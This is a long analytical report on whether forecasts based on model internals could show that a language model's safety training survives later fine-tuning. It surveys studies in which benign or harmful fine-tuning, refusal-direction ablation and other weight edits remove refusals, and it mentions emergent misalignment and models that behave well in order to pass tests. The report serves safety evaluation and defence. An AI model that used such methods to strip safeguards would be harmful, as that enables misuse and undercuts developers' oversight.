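# Could mechanistic forecasts of fine-tuning support claims that safety training is durable?

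## What do "durable safety training" and "mechanistic forecast" mean?

Safety training is the stage of building a language model in which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests and to behave harmlessly in general. Further training can weaken this behaviour, whether the aim is to break the model's safeguards or just to improve it at a task such as summarising invoices. *Durability* is how well safe behaviour survives further training. A *mechanistic forecast* uses an examination of the model's internals to predict, before a training run, which internal mechanisms the run will change and how. Good forecasts might let a developer say how durable a model's safety training is without trying every run that could undo it.

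### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network. It consists of layers of simple numerical units, usually called neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake on an example.

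The first and largest round of training is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous collection of text. Pretraining supplies most of the model's abilities, including dangerous ones. *Fine-tuning* is any further training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning in which developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Both methods adjust the model's weights, as all training does, and nothing protects the weights that matter for refusal from being changed by other training.

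Fine-tuning has two main forms. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses W + BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at the start of the run. LoRA was a way to save money and memory, but it also limits how a run can change a model, which matters for safety.

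When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *direction* is a pattern across that list, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a direction in each of 13 open chat models whose strength affects whether the model refuses. The single direction now looks like a simplification, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, with some shared machinery. A *circuit* is a set of neurons and other components that carry out a task together. This report calls directions and circuits *mechanisms* if they causally affect the model's output. Researchers test this by overwriting the relevant activations while the model is running and checking whether its output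 changes.

### Why durability is in doubt

The doubt goes back to 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for a single pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The increases were slightly smaller with Dolly, and much larger with deliberately harmful examples, despite far less data. The result on ordinary data was the surprising one, because it meant that a customer with no bad intentions could weaken a model's safeguards without noticing.

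The finding has held up on newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand lowered the starting rate to zero, but after fine-tuning the rate still rose to 85.7% for a version with 256 additional safety examples and 59.6% for one with about 10,000. A clean score before later fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of durability. The fine-tuning also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by almost 14 points, which an attentive customer might have noticed. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost under five points, and its unsafe rate still reached 63.6%.

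Much of the 2026 work tries to trace the loss of safety to particular training data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights, for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of known unsafe answers. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded 37% of the time against a small Qwen model trained on the remainder, compared with 47.7% when the model was trained on the full dataset. When a language model instead read the examples and chose the worst 20% to remove, the attack still succeeded 47.3% of the time, so the damaging examples are mostly hard to recognize by reading them.

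Filtering the data changes how bad the damage is, but Guo and colleagues found no harmless subset. They also trained on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and unsafe rates still exceeded 52% in every version of the Llama model they tried.

Extrapolating from the early stage of fine-tuning can also make a model look safer than it will turn out to be. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. At each step they measured how far the weights had moved in the direction that training on harmful data would have taken them. Most of that movement came early, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score fell below 1.

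### Durable against what?

These results differ in the data, the training method and the amount of training, so a bare claim that a model's safety training is durable leaves out most of what a reader needs. A usable definition has three parameters:

- F is a class of later fine-tuning runs. It fixes what data people may use, which training methods, and which settings.
- B is a budget, in training steps, examples or computing power.
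- t is a tolerance, the highest acceptable rate of harmful compliance on a fixed test.

Safety training is durable with respect to F, B and t if, for *every* run in F that costs at most B, the resulting model's rate of harmful compliance is at or below t.

The word "every" makes this a demanding standard, because one bad run refutes the claim, and good runs can't prove it without some reason to think that the untried ones would go the same way. The claim also covers all budgets up to B, and testing only at B can miss the worst case because damage doesn't always grow with training. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left the Llama model at 71.2%, a little below the 75.4% it reached after 100. Settings belong in F because Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates (bigger adjustments at each step) and smaller batches generally did more harm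 with the same data. The value of t means little unless the test is specified, because a model's rate on plainly worded harmful requests and its rate under an optimised jailbreak are different quantities.

The same model's safety training can be durable for one choice of F and B and fragile for another. Suppose a developer has a model that complies with 1% of a fixed set of harmful requests, and the developer will tolerate up to 5%. At first the developer offers only hosted fine-tuning, where customers upload data and the developer runs the training. F contains LoRA runs on data that has passed a content check, and B is 1,000 examples. If the worst such run would end at 4%, the safety training is durable. If the developer then raises B to 20,000 examples and the worst run would end at 12%, the safety training is fragile. Now suppose B stays at 1,000 but the developer publishes the weights,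 so F grows to include full fine-tuning on any data. If the worst run would then end at 90%, the safety training is also fragile.

Real measurements show the same pattern. The table gives the rates that Guo and colleagues found after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Later fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 4.5% |
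| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 9.1% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 57.9% |

With a tolerance of 10%, the Llama model passes only with LoRA on 100 examples, while the Qwen model passes both LoRA tests. Each failure refutes any durability claim whose F and B cover that run. The passes are weaker evidence because each is an average over two random seeds on one dataset, and the definition concerns the worst run.

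A developer's control over F depends on how the model is released. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted service, the only setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. With an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, F includes any fine-tuning that anyone chooses to do, and the developer can't recall the model afterwards. It also helps to specify whether F includes deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) treats accidental and intentional removal as separate threats and provides different training data for testing each.

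### What makes a forecast mechanistic

In this report, a forecast is mechanistic if the forecaster commits to it before the fine-tuning run, draws on the model's internals to make it, and names the mechanism that will change.

Suppose a customer is about to fine-tune a model on 5,000 support tickets. A behavioural forecast might be that harmful compliance will rise from 2% to 10%. A mechanistic forecast might be that the run will leave the refusal direction in place but halve its strength on harmful requests. If a researcher examines the model after fine-tuning and finds the refusal direction at half strength, that is an analysis rather than a forecast. Even if the analysis is excellent, the researcher was free to look for a mechanism that fitted the outcome. A mechanistic forecast can also be wrong when the behavioural forecast is right, because compliance may rise to exactly 10% for a different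 reason.

The forecast in this example is *reuse*, meaning that fine-tuning changes when or how strongly an existing mechanism acts but leaves the mechanism in place. The alternative is *replacement*, in which fine-tuning builds a new mechanism that takes over the old one's function. A related term, *wrapper*, means a small, localised change that masks or redirects a capability but leaves it intact.

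Most existing methods for predicting training runs fail at least one of the tests. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions of the dataset and a short trial run to predict how well a fine-tuned model will perform, but it names no mechanism. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) is even further from passing, since it has language models forecast the rest of a run's loss curve (the record of its errors) from the early part. Guo and colleagues give a mechanistic explanation for the collapse of refusal, locating the change in the model's last layers, but they reached it by comparing models before and after training, so it is not a forecast.

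*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder case. Its method averages the activations that a candidate dataset produces in a model before it is trained on that data, adds the average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions, and uses the answers to predict its behaviour after training. The method is applied before the training run and uses the model's internals, but it fails the third test because it predicts a rate of biased or unsafe answers without identifying which mechanism would change. The gradient scores of Reddy and colleagues have the same limitation, since they rank examples by risk but don't identify which mechanism the risky ones would alter.

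The closest fit is the method of Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, who complain that ordinary interpretability is "retrospective" and try to estimate which neurons will carry a task once fine-tuning has taught it. They begin with each neuron's present causal effect on the task, E. They then take a tiny step of training, on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate, to see which way the weights move, and extrapolate:

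E after ≈ E before + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Here θ stands for the current weights, Δθ for the tiny step, and K for how many times further the full run will go. S measures how quickly the neuron's effect changes as the weights move, and the formula averages S at the two ends of the path. Since nobody knows K in advance, the method averages over ten values of it. It seems fair to allow the tiny step, even though it is already training, as long as the forecast is fixed before the real run begins. The bigger problem is that the method picks out neurons that a *new* task will need, whereas durability depends on what happens to the neurons that refusal already uses.

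Other work starts from a mechanism and tries to predict how training will affect it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, can be used to flag training examples likely to shift a model along one of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines why fine-tuning on narrow bad advice can make a model behave badly in general. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning, then blocked them throughout the run. Broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% of answers to none, while blocking random directions had no effect. Nadaf also used gradients at the first training step to forecast how far training would shift a behavioural score towards misaligned answers. The paper names a mechanism and makes a numerical forecast,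 but it does not combine them as a full mechanistic forecast would.

### Two training runs, two forecasts

"Before fine-tuning" is ambiguous, because a deployed model has usually been fine-tuned already. A *safety-training forecast* starts from the pretrained model and predicts what safety training will do to it, for instance whether refusal will use an existing ability to recognise harmful requests. A *later-run forecast* starts from the safety-trained model and predicts what further fine-tuning will do to the refusal mechanism, so only this kind of forecast is directly about durability.

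Knowing how safety training produced refusal isn't enough to predict how easily later fine-tuning will remove it. In Guo and colleagues' results, a Llama model trained with about 10,000 extra safety examples gave unsafe answers to 11.0% of harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and to 59.6% after full fine-tuning on the same number. The safety training was the same in both cases, so a forecast of that training alone could not have predicted the difference. Such a forecast might still help show which mechanism to track when forecasting a later run.

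"Pre-existing" here means that Nadaf's directions existed before the harmful fine-tuning. The model they came from had already been through instruction tuning and alignment, so, as Nadaf acknowledges, the structure could have come from either pretraining or the developer's own fine-tuning.

The two forecasts also differ in what a developer can know in advance. The developer has the data, method and settings for safety training, but may have none of these for later fine-tuning. Durability is a claim about every run in F, and a correct forecast for one customer's dataset covers only one of those runs.

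## What would a reliable forecast allow a developer to claim?

A developer with a pretrained model and a plan for its safety training might ask a forecaster who is always right what that training will produce. If the forecast is that refusal will be easy to remove, that is enough to refute a claim that the training is durable. A forecast that refusal will be deeply built into the model supports the claim only with several further premises.

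### If refusal will be a wrapper

Suppose the forecast is that safety training will suppress the model's ability to answer harmful requests without removing it, and that a few dozen steps of ordinary fine-tuning will undo the suppression. The developer can act on this forecast before paying for the training and before anyone else has the model.

If the forecast was unfavourable, the developer could change the training data or the method, including when safety material is introduced. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on fixed data sources and varied when they began adding safety material, such as refusals and rewritten versions of harmful texts. They then fine-tuned the models on grade-school maths problems. The starting point affected how often the models complied with harmful requests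 afterwards. Starting 20% of the way through pretraining was among the best options under ordinary sampling, but a decoding method that steers away from flagged content worked best when the safety material was there from the beginning.

A more drastic option is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. If no practical change improves the forecast, the developer can restrict who trains the model by keeping the weights private or offering hosted fine-tuning only on narrow terms.

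One credible route to removal is enough to justify all this, because a single run in F that removes refusal refutes a durability claim, even if many others leave refusal intact. The route does have to be in F. If a wrapper comes off only under full fine-tuning, a provider that offers only LoRA could still claim durability under LoRA. A developer about to publish the weights can't limit the claim this way, because anyone who downloads them can run full fine-tuning.

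Even a forecaster with a mixed record would be useful when it predicts that safety training will fail, because that prediction is easy to check. The forecast names a way to undo the training, so the developer can apply the planned safety training to a trial copy of the model, try that method and see whether refusal collapses. If it doesn't, the developer has lost some time and money, but the mistaken forecast hasn't led anyone to release a fragile model.

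### If refusal will be deeply integrated

Now suppose the forecast is that refusal will depend on many components spread across the model's layers, and that the same components will also do ordinary work, such as figuring out what a user wants. It's tempting to conclude that the safety training will be durable. But the forecast describes the model as safety training will leave it, and durability depends on what happens next. To get from one to the other, the developer needs at least three more premises:

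1. Any later run that pushes harmful compliance above t has to alter the integrated mechanism, because there is no way around it.
2. Altering the mechanism that much costs more than B, or damages the model so badly that the person doing it would give up.
3. F and B cover what people will really do with the model.

The first premise could fail even if refusal were fully integrated. Integration makes a mechanism hard to dismantle, but fine-tuning might leave it intact and bypass it, either by building something new that overrides it or by stopping its signal from reaching the output.

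The second premise depends a lot on who is doing the training. If breaking refusal also breaks the model's grasp of what users want, that matters to someone who needs a highly capable model. A fraudster who wants passable phishing emails may not care. Anyone patient enough can also try to repair the damage with more training. An honest customer isn't trying to remove refusal and won't give up any performance to do so. Training would tend to preserve the shared components in that case, because damaging them would hurt performance on the customer's own task. This protection is weak if the task, such as sorting invoices, doesn't use those components much.

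A forecast also needs to express the effort of removing safety training in units that matter to an attacker, such as time and money. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A correct forecast that integration will make refusal ten times harder to remove could mean that removal costs $300 instead of $30, which would deter very few people. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one way to address this, using an example safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, and a second model then estimates how much real-world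 misuse that effort would prevent. A mechanistic forecast could supply part of the first estimate, but the second requires knowledge of attackers, which can't be learned by looking inside a language model.

A forecast of fine-tuning doesn't cover the other ways people can change a model. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting weights), merging two models, and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) among the changes that can impair safety. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit includes refusal ablation, which edits the weights to erase the refusal direction. It needs no training and less computing power than fine-tuning, and in their tests it did less harm to the model's answers to harmless questions. This report defines durability only in terms of later training, so a safety case for an open-weight model would need a separate argument about edits like these.

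Forecasts of later training runs could establish the first two premises if they covered all of F. How hard that is depends on who does the later training.

### What each kind of release requires

The easiest case is the developer's own later training. A developer might want to teach a safety-trained model a new programming language or better use of a search tool. F may then contain a single run, whose data, method and settings the developer has already chosen, and nobody is trying to undo the safety training. The developer needs to claim only that this run will leave harmful compliance at or below t, and one accurate later-run forecast would come close to establishing that. If the claim were wrong, testing before release could reveal the error, and the developer could go back to the earlier weights.

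A forecast could also help developers decide how much of that testing to repeat. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, asks developers of the most advanced models to run light evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by stages of development or amounts of training compute. It also requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, but lets developers rely on parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Developers would have a reason to keep an earlier test result if they could reliably forecast that a run would leave the refusal mechanism unchanged. If they forecast that the run would replace the mechanism, they would have a reason to test again from scratch, even if the compliance rate on the usual questions hadn't changed.

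With hosted fine-tuning, the provider doesn't know what data customers will bring, but it controls which data it accepts, which settings it allows and how long runs can last. The natural durability claim is that harmful compliance will stay at or below a threshold t after any run that passes the provider's data check and stays within its limits. This claim covers a very large number of datasets, some of which may come from people who have worked out how to get past the check.

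A host needs less, however, because it can inspect each model before anyone uses it. Microsoft says in its Azure documentation that it screens the training data, stops the job if the data contains too much harmful content, and tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. The host can then claim that no model above t will go into service, even if some runs produce one. That claim depends on the quality of the test and doesn't require durability. The host could use a forecast to decide which limits to set and which models to examine most closely.

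One candidate is a limit on the length of a run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that Nadaf studied, developed late in training, after models had learned the target task. Stopping early could therefore keep most of the benefit and avoid the harm. But refusal doesn't always last until late in training. Guo and colleagues found that 100 ordinary examples were enough to wreck it under full fine-tuning. If a forecaster could tell in advance which pattern a given run would follow, the host wouldn't have to guess at a limit.

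A host can also stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict self-serve fine-tuning. According to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Ending the service does not immediately remove the models that customers have already fine-tuned, which will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

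A developer that releases open weights needs the strongest claim, because F then includes any fine-tuning at all and the developer can't recall the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that an update had made it excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

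An unlimited durability claim for open weights would be false, since Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The most a developer can claim is that undoing them will take at least a certain amount of resources. O'Brien and colleagues make this kind of claim about dangerous knowledge, reporting resistance to up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of biothreat-related text. For refusal, the developer would have to add that undoing the safeguards will stay expensive enough for as long as the model remains useful to attackers. Computing power gets cheaper and attack methods improve, so the developer's claim could stop being true even if the forecast about the model was correct.

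Casper and colleagues suggest that developers widen access in stages before publishing the weights. Hosted fine-tuning could be one stage, and they note that developers would usually leave the training data unrestricted during it, to see what people will do once the weights are public. That would be a good test of a favourable forecast while the developer can still change its plans.

### Why not just run the fine-tuning and measure?

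The obvious objection to forecasting is that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. A developer who wants to know whether refusal survives fine-tuning can train the model and test it.

OpenAI did something close to this before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observed that developers usually test the version they are about to release, although a determined attacker will use a modified one. To estimate the worst that such an attacker could do, they fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that the fine-tuned model was weaker overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in those areas. They also concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities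 of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. These findings contributed to the decision to release. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability. Outside experts made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

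The study makes a good case for direct testing, but it didn't show that refusal was durable. Further training cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving the model's general capabilities. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that, even without its safeguards, the model would not be too dangerous to publish. When a developer can make that argument, it is better than a durability claim because it holds however easily the safeguards can be removed. Developers won't always be able to make it. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably need new approaches, such as ways of preventing users from training a model towards certain tasks. A developer in that position would need to show that its safeguards were durable.

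The study also shows that a test result needs a supporting argument. Wallace and colleagues drew a conclusion about attackers in general from a limited number of runs. This relies on the argument that real attackers would be unlikely to do better, because OpenAI used its own best training methods and assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. That seems reasonable, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have fallen short of the maximum, since their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple.

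Forecasts have three advantages over tests of this kind. First, a developer can use them to choose among safety-training methods before paying for any. The comparison by Sam and colleagues required a separate pretraining run for each schedule. That is affordable for small models, but a single training run of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so comparing four schedules at that size would take more than eight million. A forecaster could examine a partly trained model and rule out the weak candidates. This wouldn't work for safety material introduced at the first step, when there is no trained model to examine, and it would save less for safety fine-tuning, which costs much less than pretraining. A developer could also compare the options without a forecast by trying them on small models, though the ranking might not hold for a large one.

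Forecasts might also cover runs that nobody has tried. Five learning rates, four run lengths, three training methods and twenty datasets make 1,200 combinations, or 3,600 runs with three random seeds each, and an attacker could choose from far more than twenty datasets. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, and add that nobody yet understands in general which attacks a developer needs to test and which are redundant. Mechanistic forecasts could help identify the redundant ones. If 900 of the 1,200 combinations would weaken refusal by acting on the same direction in the same way, the developer could test the harshest few and have reason to believe that the rest would do less damage.

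The remaining advantage of a mechanistic forecast is that it can explain why safety training lasts. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) argues that evaluators should judge whether developers understand what sort of model they have and why they got it, as well as how the model behaves. Hubinger's main worry is a model that behaves well in order to pass its tests, but the argument also applies to durability. A developer who knows why refusal survived 50 fine-tuning runs is better placed to judge whether it will survive another than a developer who knows only that it survived.

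Hubinger is nevertheless sceptical of using predictions to measure understanding. A forecaster who succeeds on cases that an evaluator can check may not succeed on the cases that matter, and a developer could make excellent predictions by training a similar model and seeing what it does. Requiring the forecaster to name a mechanism helps only a little, since the developer could also look inside the similar model. Training a similar model is a good way to find out what will happen in a single planned run. But it gives no reason to expect the same result from different data or a different method, and a durability claim needs a forecast that provides such a reason.

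When a fine-tuning run will happen anyway, as when a host trains a customer's model, testing the finished model still gives better evidence about it than any forecast. Testing measures harmful compliance itself, while a forecast that the refusal direction will fall to half strength has to be converted into a compliance rate before it can be compared with t. A test can also catch a failure that works through a mechanism the forecaster didn't consider.

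Fully testing every fine-tuned model is expensive, but there may be cheaper ways to check a model after training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) explores having models describe how fine-tuning has shifted their safety, using 213 fine-tuned models from the sharing site Hugging Face and 13 categories of safety. The paper proposes this as a first check before full evaluation, for example when a company has trained a customer-support model on ordinary conversations and wants to know whether refusal has weakened. If checks like this prove accurate, hosts will use them for some of the purposes that forecasts might otherwise serve.

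A developer also has little reason to rely on a forecast when an attack takes minutes and costs tens of dollars, because it can run the attack itself for the same price. Forecasts are most useful when a single trial is expensive, as with new pretraining schedules or attackers with millions to spend, and when there are too many possible runs to try.

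## What is the evidence that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper?

Much of the early evidence that fine-tuning hides abilities without removing them comes from very small models. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial tasks such as counting letters, fine-tuned them on related tasks, and then looked for the original ability inside them. They usually found it, masked by what they called a "wrapper". They warned that fine-tuning a model for something else could accidentally remove its safety wrapper, although none of their own models had learned to refuse anything.

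### What a wrapper is

Jain and colleagues divide a prompt into text that identifies the task, such as "count the letter a", and the data x, such as a string of letters. A capability is a function f that maps x to the right answer. A model possesses the capability if, for every prompt that sets this task, a linear readout at some layer gives f(x). A linear readout is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so it can do very little of the computation itself.

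Under this definition, a model can have a capability and never display it. This is deliberate, because it lets researchers ask whether fine-tuning removed a capability or only stopped it from affecting the output.

An old capability f is *strongly relevant* to a new task if fine-tuning can turn it into g∘f, which applies f and then some further function g to the result, and g∘f gives the right answer on every fine-tuning example and across the rest of the task. It is *weakly relevant* if g∘f gives the right answer on every fine-tuning example but fails more widely. For a model learning to continue film reviews in the same spirit, the ability to recognise sentiment is strongly relevant, but the ability to spot negative words is only weakly relevant because it fails on a review that begins "The movie was definitely not bad."

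When the old capability was weakly relevant, Jain and colleagues could often locate g in particular neurons or layers in the second half of the model. They call g the wrapper and g∘f a wrapped capability. A wrapper in this strict sense takes the old capability's output as its input, so it works only as long as the old capability does.

### Counting the wrong letter

The main experiment used a model of about three million parameters. Given a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, it counted how often a particular letter occurred in the last 40 positions. In one version of pretraining, 99.9% of the counting prompts were for *a* and 0.1% were for *b*. After this pretraining, the model counted *a* perfectly but got *b* right only 27% of the time. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some runs they planted a shortcut in the data by making every string contain one more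 *b* than *a*.

The shortcut makes counting b unnecessary. If a string has nine a's, it must have ten b's, so a model that can already count a only has to add one. Here f counts the a's and g(n) = n + 1. Learning to add one takes a much smaller change to the weights than learning to count a new letter, and the model took the shortcut. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, it counted b with 100% accuracy on new strings that followed the pattern and 0% accuracy on strings that didn't. On the strings that didn't, its accuracy at counting a also dropped, from 100% to 17.5%. Anyone who looked only at the model's outputs would have concluded that it had forgotten how to count a.

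### Looking for the old ability

Jain and colleagues looked for the lost ability in four ways, because any one of these methods can mislead.

Researchers first tested whether fine-tuning had erased a model's ability to count occurrences of a by deleting neurons, choosing those whose removal looked most likely to reduce counting errors. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability, and performance on the new task fell as it returned. This is probably the best evidence for a wrapper, since deletion can't teach a model to count and so should not have restored an ability that fine-tuning had erased. The researchers did use the old task to choose the neurons, which added a little information about it, though surely not enough to specify a counting procedure.

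They also trained linear readouts, known as probes, on each of the model's six blocks of layers. In most cases the probes could still read the count of a, starting at about the same depth as before fine-tuning. The probes did worse when a weakly relevant capability was combined with the higher of two learning rates. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model could still use it.

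The third test used models that the researchers had built rather than trained. They used Tracr, which converts a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so they knew exactly how these models counted. Transformers use an operation called attention to draw on other positions in the text. In the original counting model, the attention went to every a. After fine-tuning on b with the shortcut, it still went to the a's, even though the training rewarded only correct counts of b.

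The last test, *reverse fine-tuning*, retrains the model on its original task and measures how quickly the ability returns. A fast return is called *revival*. The ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps when it was strongly relevant to the fine-tuning task, and in about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant, as in the version described above. A control model that had learned to count only *b* took 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and did so only at the higher learning rate.

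The fastest revivals came from models that were already good at counting both letters before fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly strengthened these models' use of one ability. In the case that best fits their strict definition of a wrapper, revival took two-thirds as long as learning from scratch, which is a real saving but doesn't suggest that the wrapper is easy to remove.

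Two further experiments come closer to safety training. In one, Jain and colleagues taught a model to give a wrong answer whenever a prompt asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning undid this active suppression about as quickly as before, and probes could still read the true count. In the other, they imitated a jailbreak by giving the model several names for the counting task during pretraining, then fine-tuning it under only one. The model seemed unable to count a's under that name but still counted them perfectly under the others, as long as b's had been common enough in pretraining.

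In all these experiments, the first round of fine-tuning stands in for safety training, and reverse fine-tuning stands in for the later run. But reverse fine-tuning trains directly on the suppressed task, so the experiments are better evidence about someone trying to recover a forbidden ability than about a customer fine-tuning a model to help with invoices.

### Bringing back the plot twist

Jain and colleagues repeated the exercise with something closer to a real language model. They trained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with labels for features such as dialogue or a plot twist. The models learned to write a story with a twist on request. The researchers then tried to remove that ability in three ways:

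- Filtering removed every story with a twist from the fine-tuning data.
- Relabelling did the same, and also changed requests for foreshadowing into requests for a twist.
- False requests also began with filtering, then added a request for a twist to stories that had none.

The third method most resembles safety training, because its training data repeatedly pair the unwanted request with an acceptable answer. Reverse fine-tuning then used only stories with twists. A control model was pretrained on data without twists. The table gives the share of generated stories that a separate classifier labeled as containing a twist.

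| Method and learning rate | Before reversal | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Relabelling, higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Relabelling, lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| False requests, higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| False requests, lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

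After 30 steps, the six models put a twist in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. Part of that lead existed before the reversal began, when four of the six were still writing many twists. The two models trained on false requests are the fairest comparison because they started level with the control, and their lead at 30 steps was smaller. Each percentage also seems to come from only about 16 stories, since all but one are rounded sixteenths. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% is two stories.

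By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so this measure is evidence only about how fast the ability returns. Prediction error on stories with twists supports the wrapper account more clearly. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes also found nearly as much information about twists in these models as in the original, particularly after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate.

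### When fine-tuning changed more than the surface

The paper's abstract concludes that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". The exceptions are informative because they depend on things a developer or an attacker can choose.

In the compiled counting model, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the learning rate and on whether the data contained a shortcut. When there was no shortcut and the learning rate was high enough, attention shifted to the b's, so fine-tuning had changed the computation itself. At a medium rate, the model still attended to the a's as well, and reverse fine-tuning could revive the old task. At the highest rate, fine-tuning damaged the original mechanism, and revival failed. By contrast, the trained counting models regained their old ability even after fine-tuning at the highest rate that Jain and colleagues tried on them.

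Another compiled model was more fragile. Its program sorted the letters in a string and returned the one at a given rank, and the model was then fine-tuned to return the letter at a different rank. The obvious wrapper would keep the sorting step and change only which position the model reads. Fine-tuning produced this wrapper at a very low learning rate. At two higher rates, including one that had left the counting model's attention pattern intact, it distorted the sorting step.

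The wrapper result holds for a range of settings, but Jain and colleagues studied only learning rates well below those of pretraining, because people usually fine-tune that way. A developer who wanted to alter a capability more deeply would have a reason to use a higher rate.

### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

In larger models, researchers map the circuit for a task before and after fine-tuning and compare the two, because they can't rely on a hand-written program to show how the model works. They have found clear cases of reuse, but also changes that don't fit the wrapper idea.

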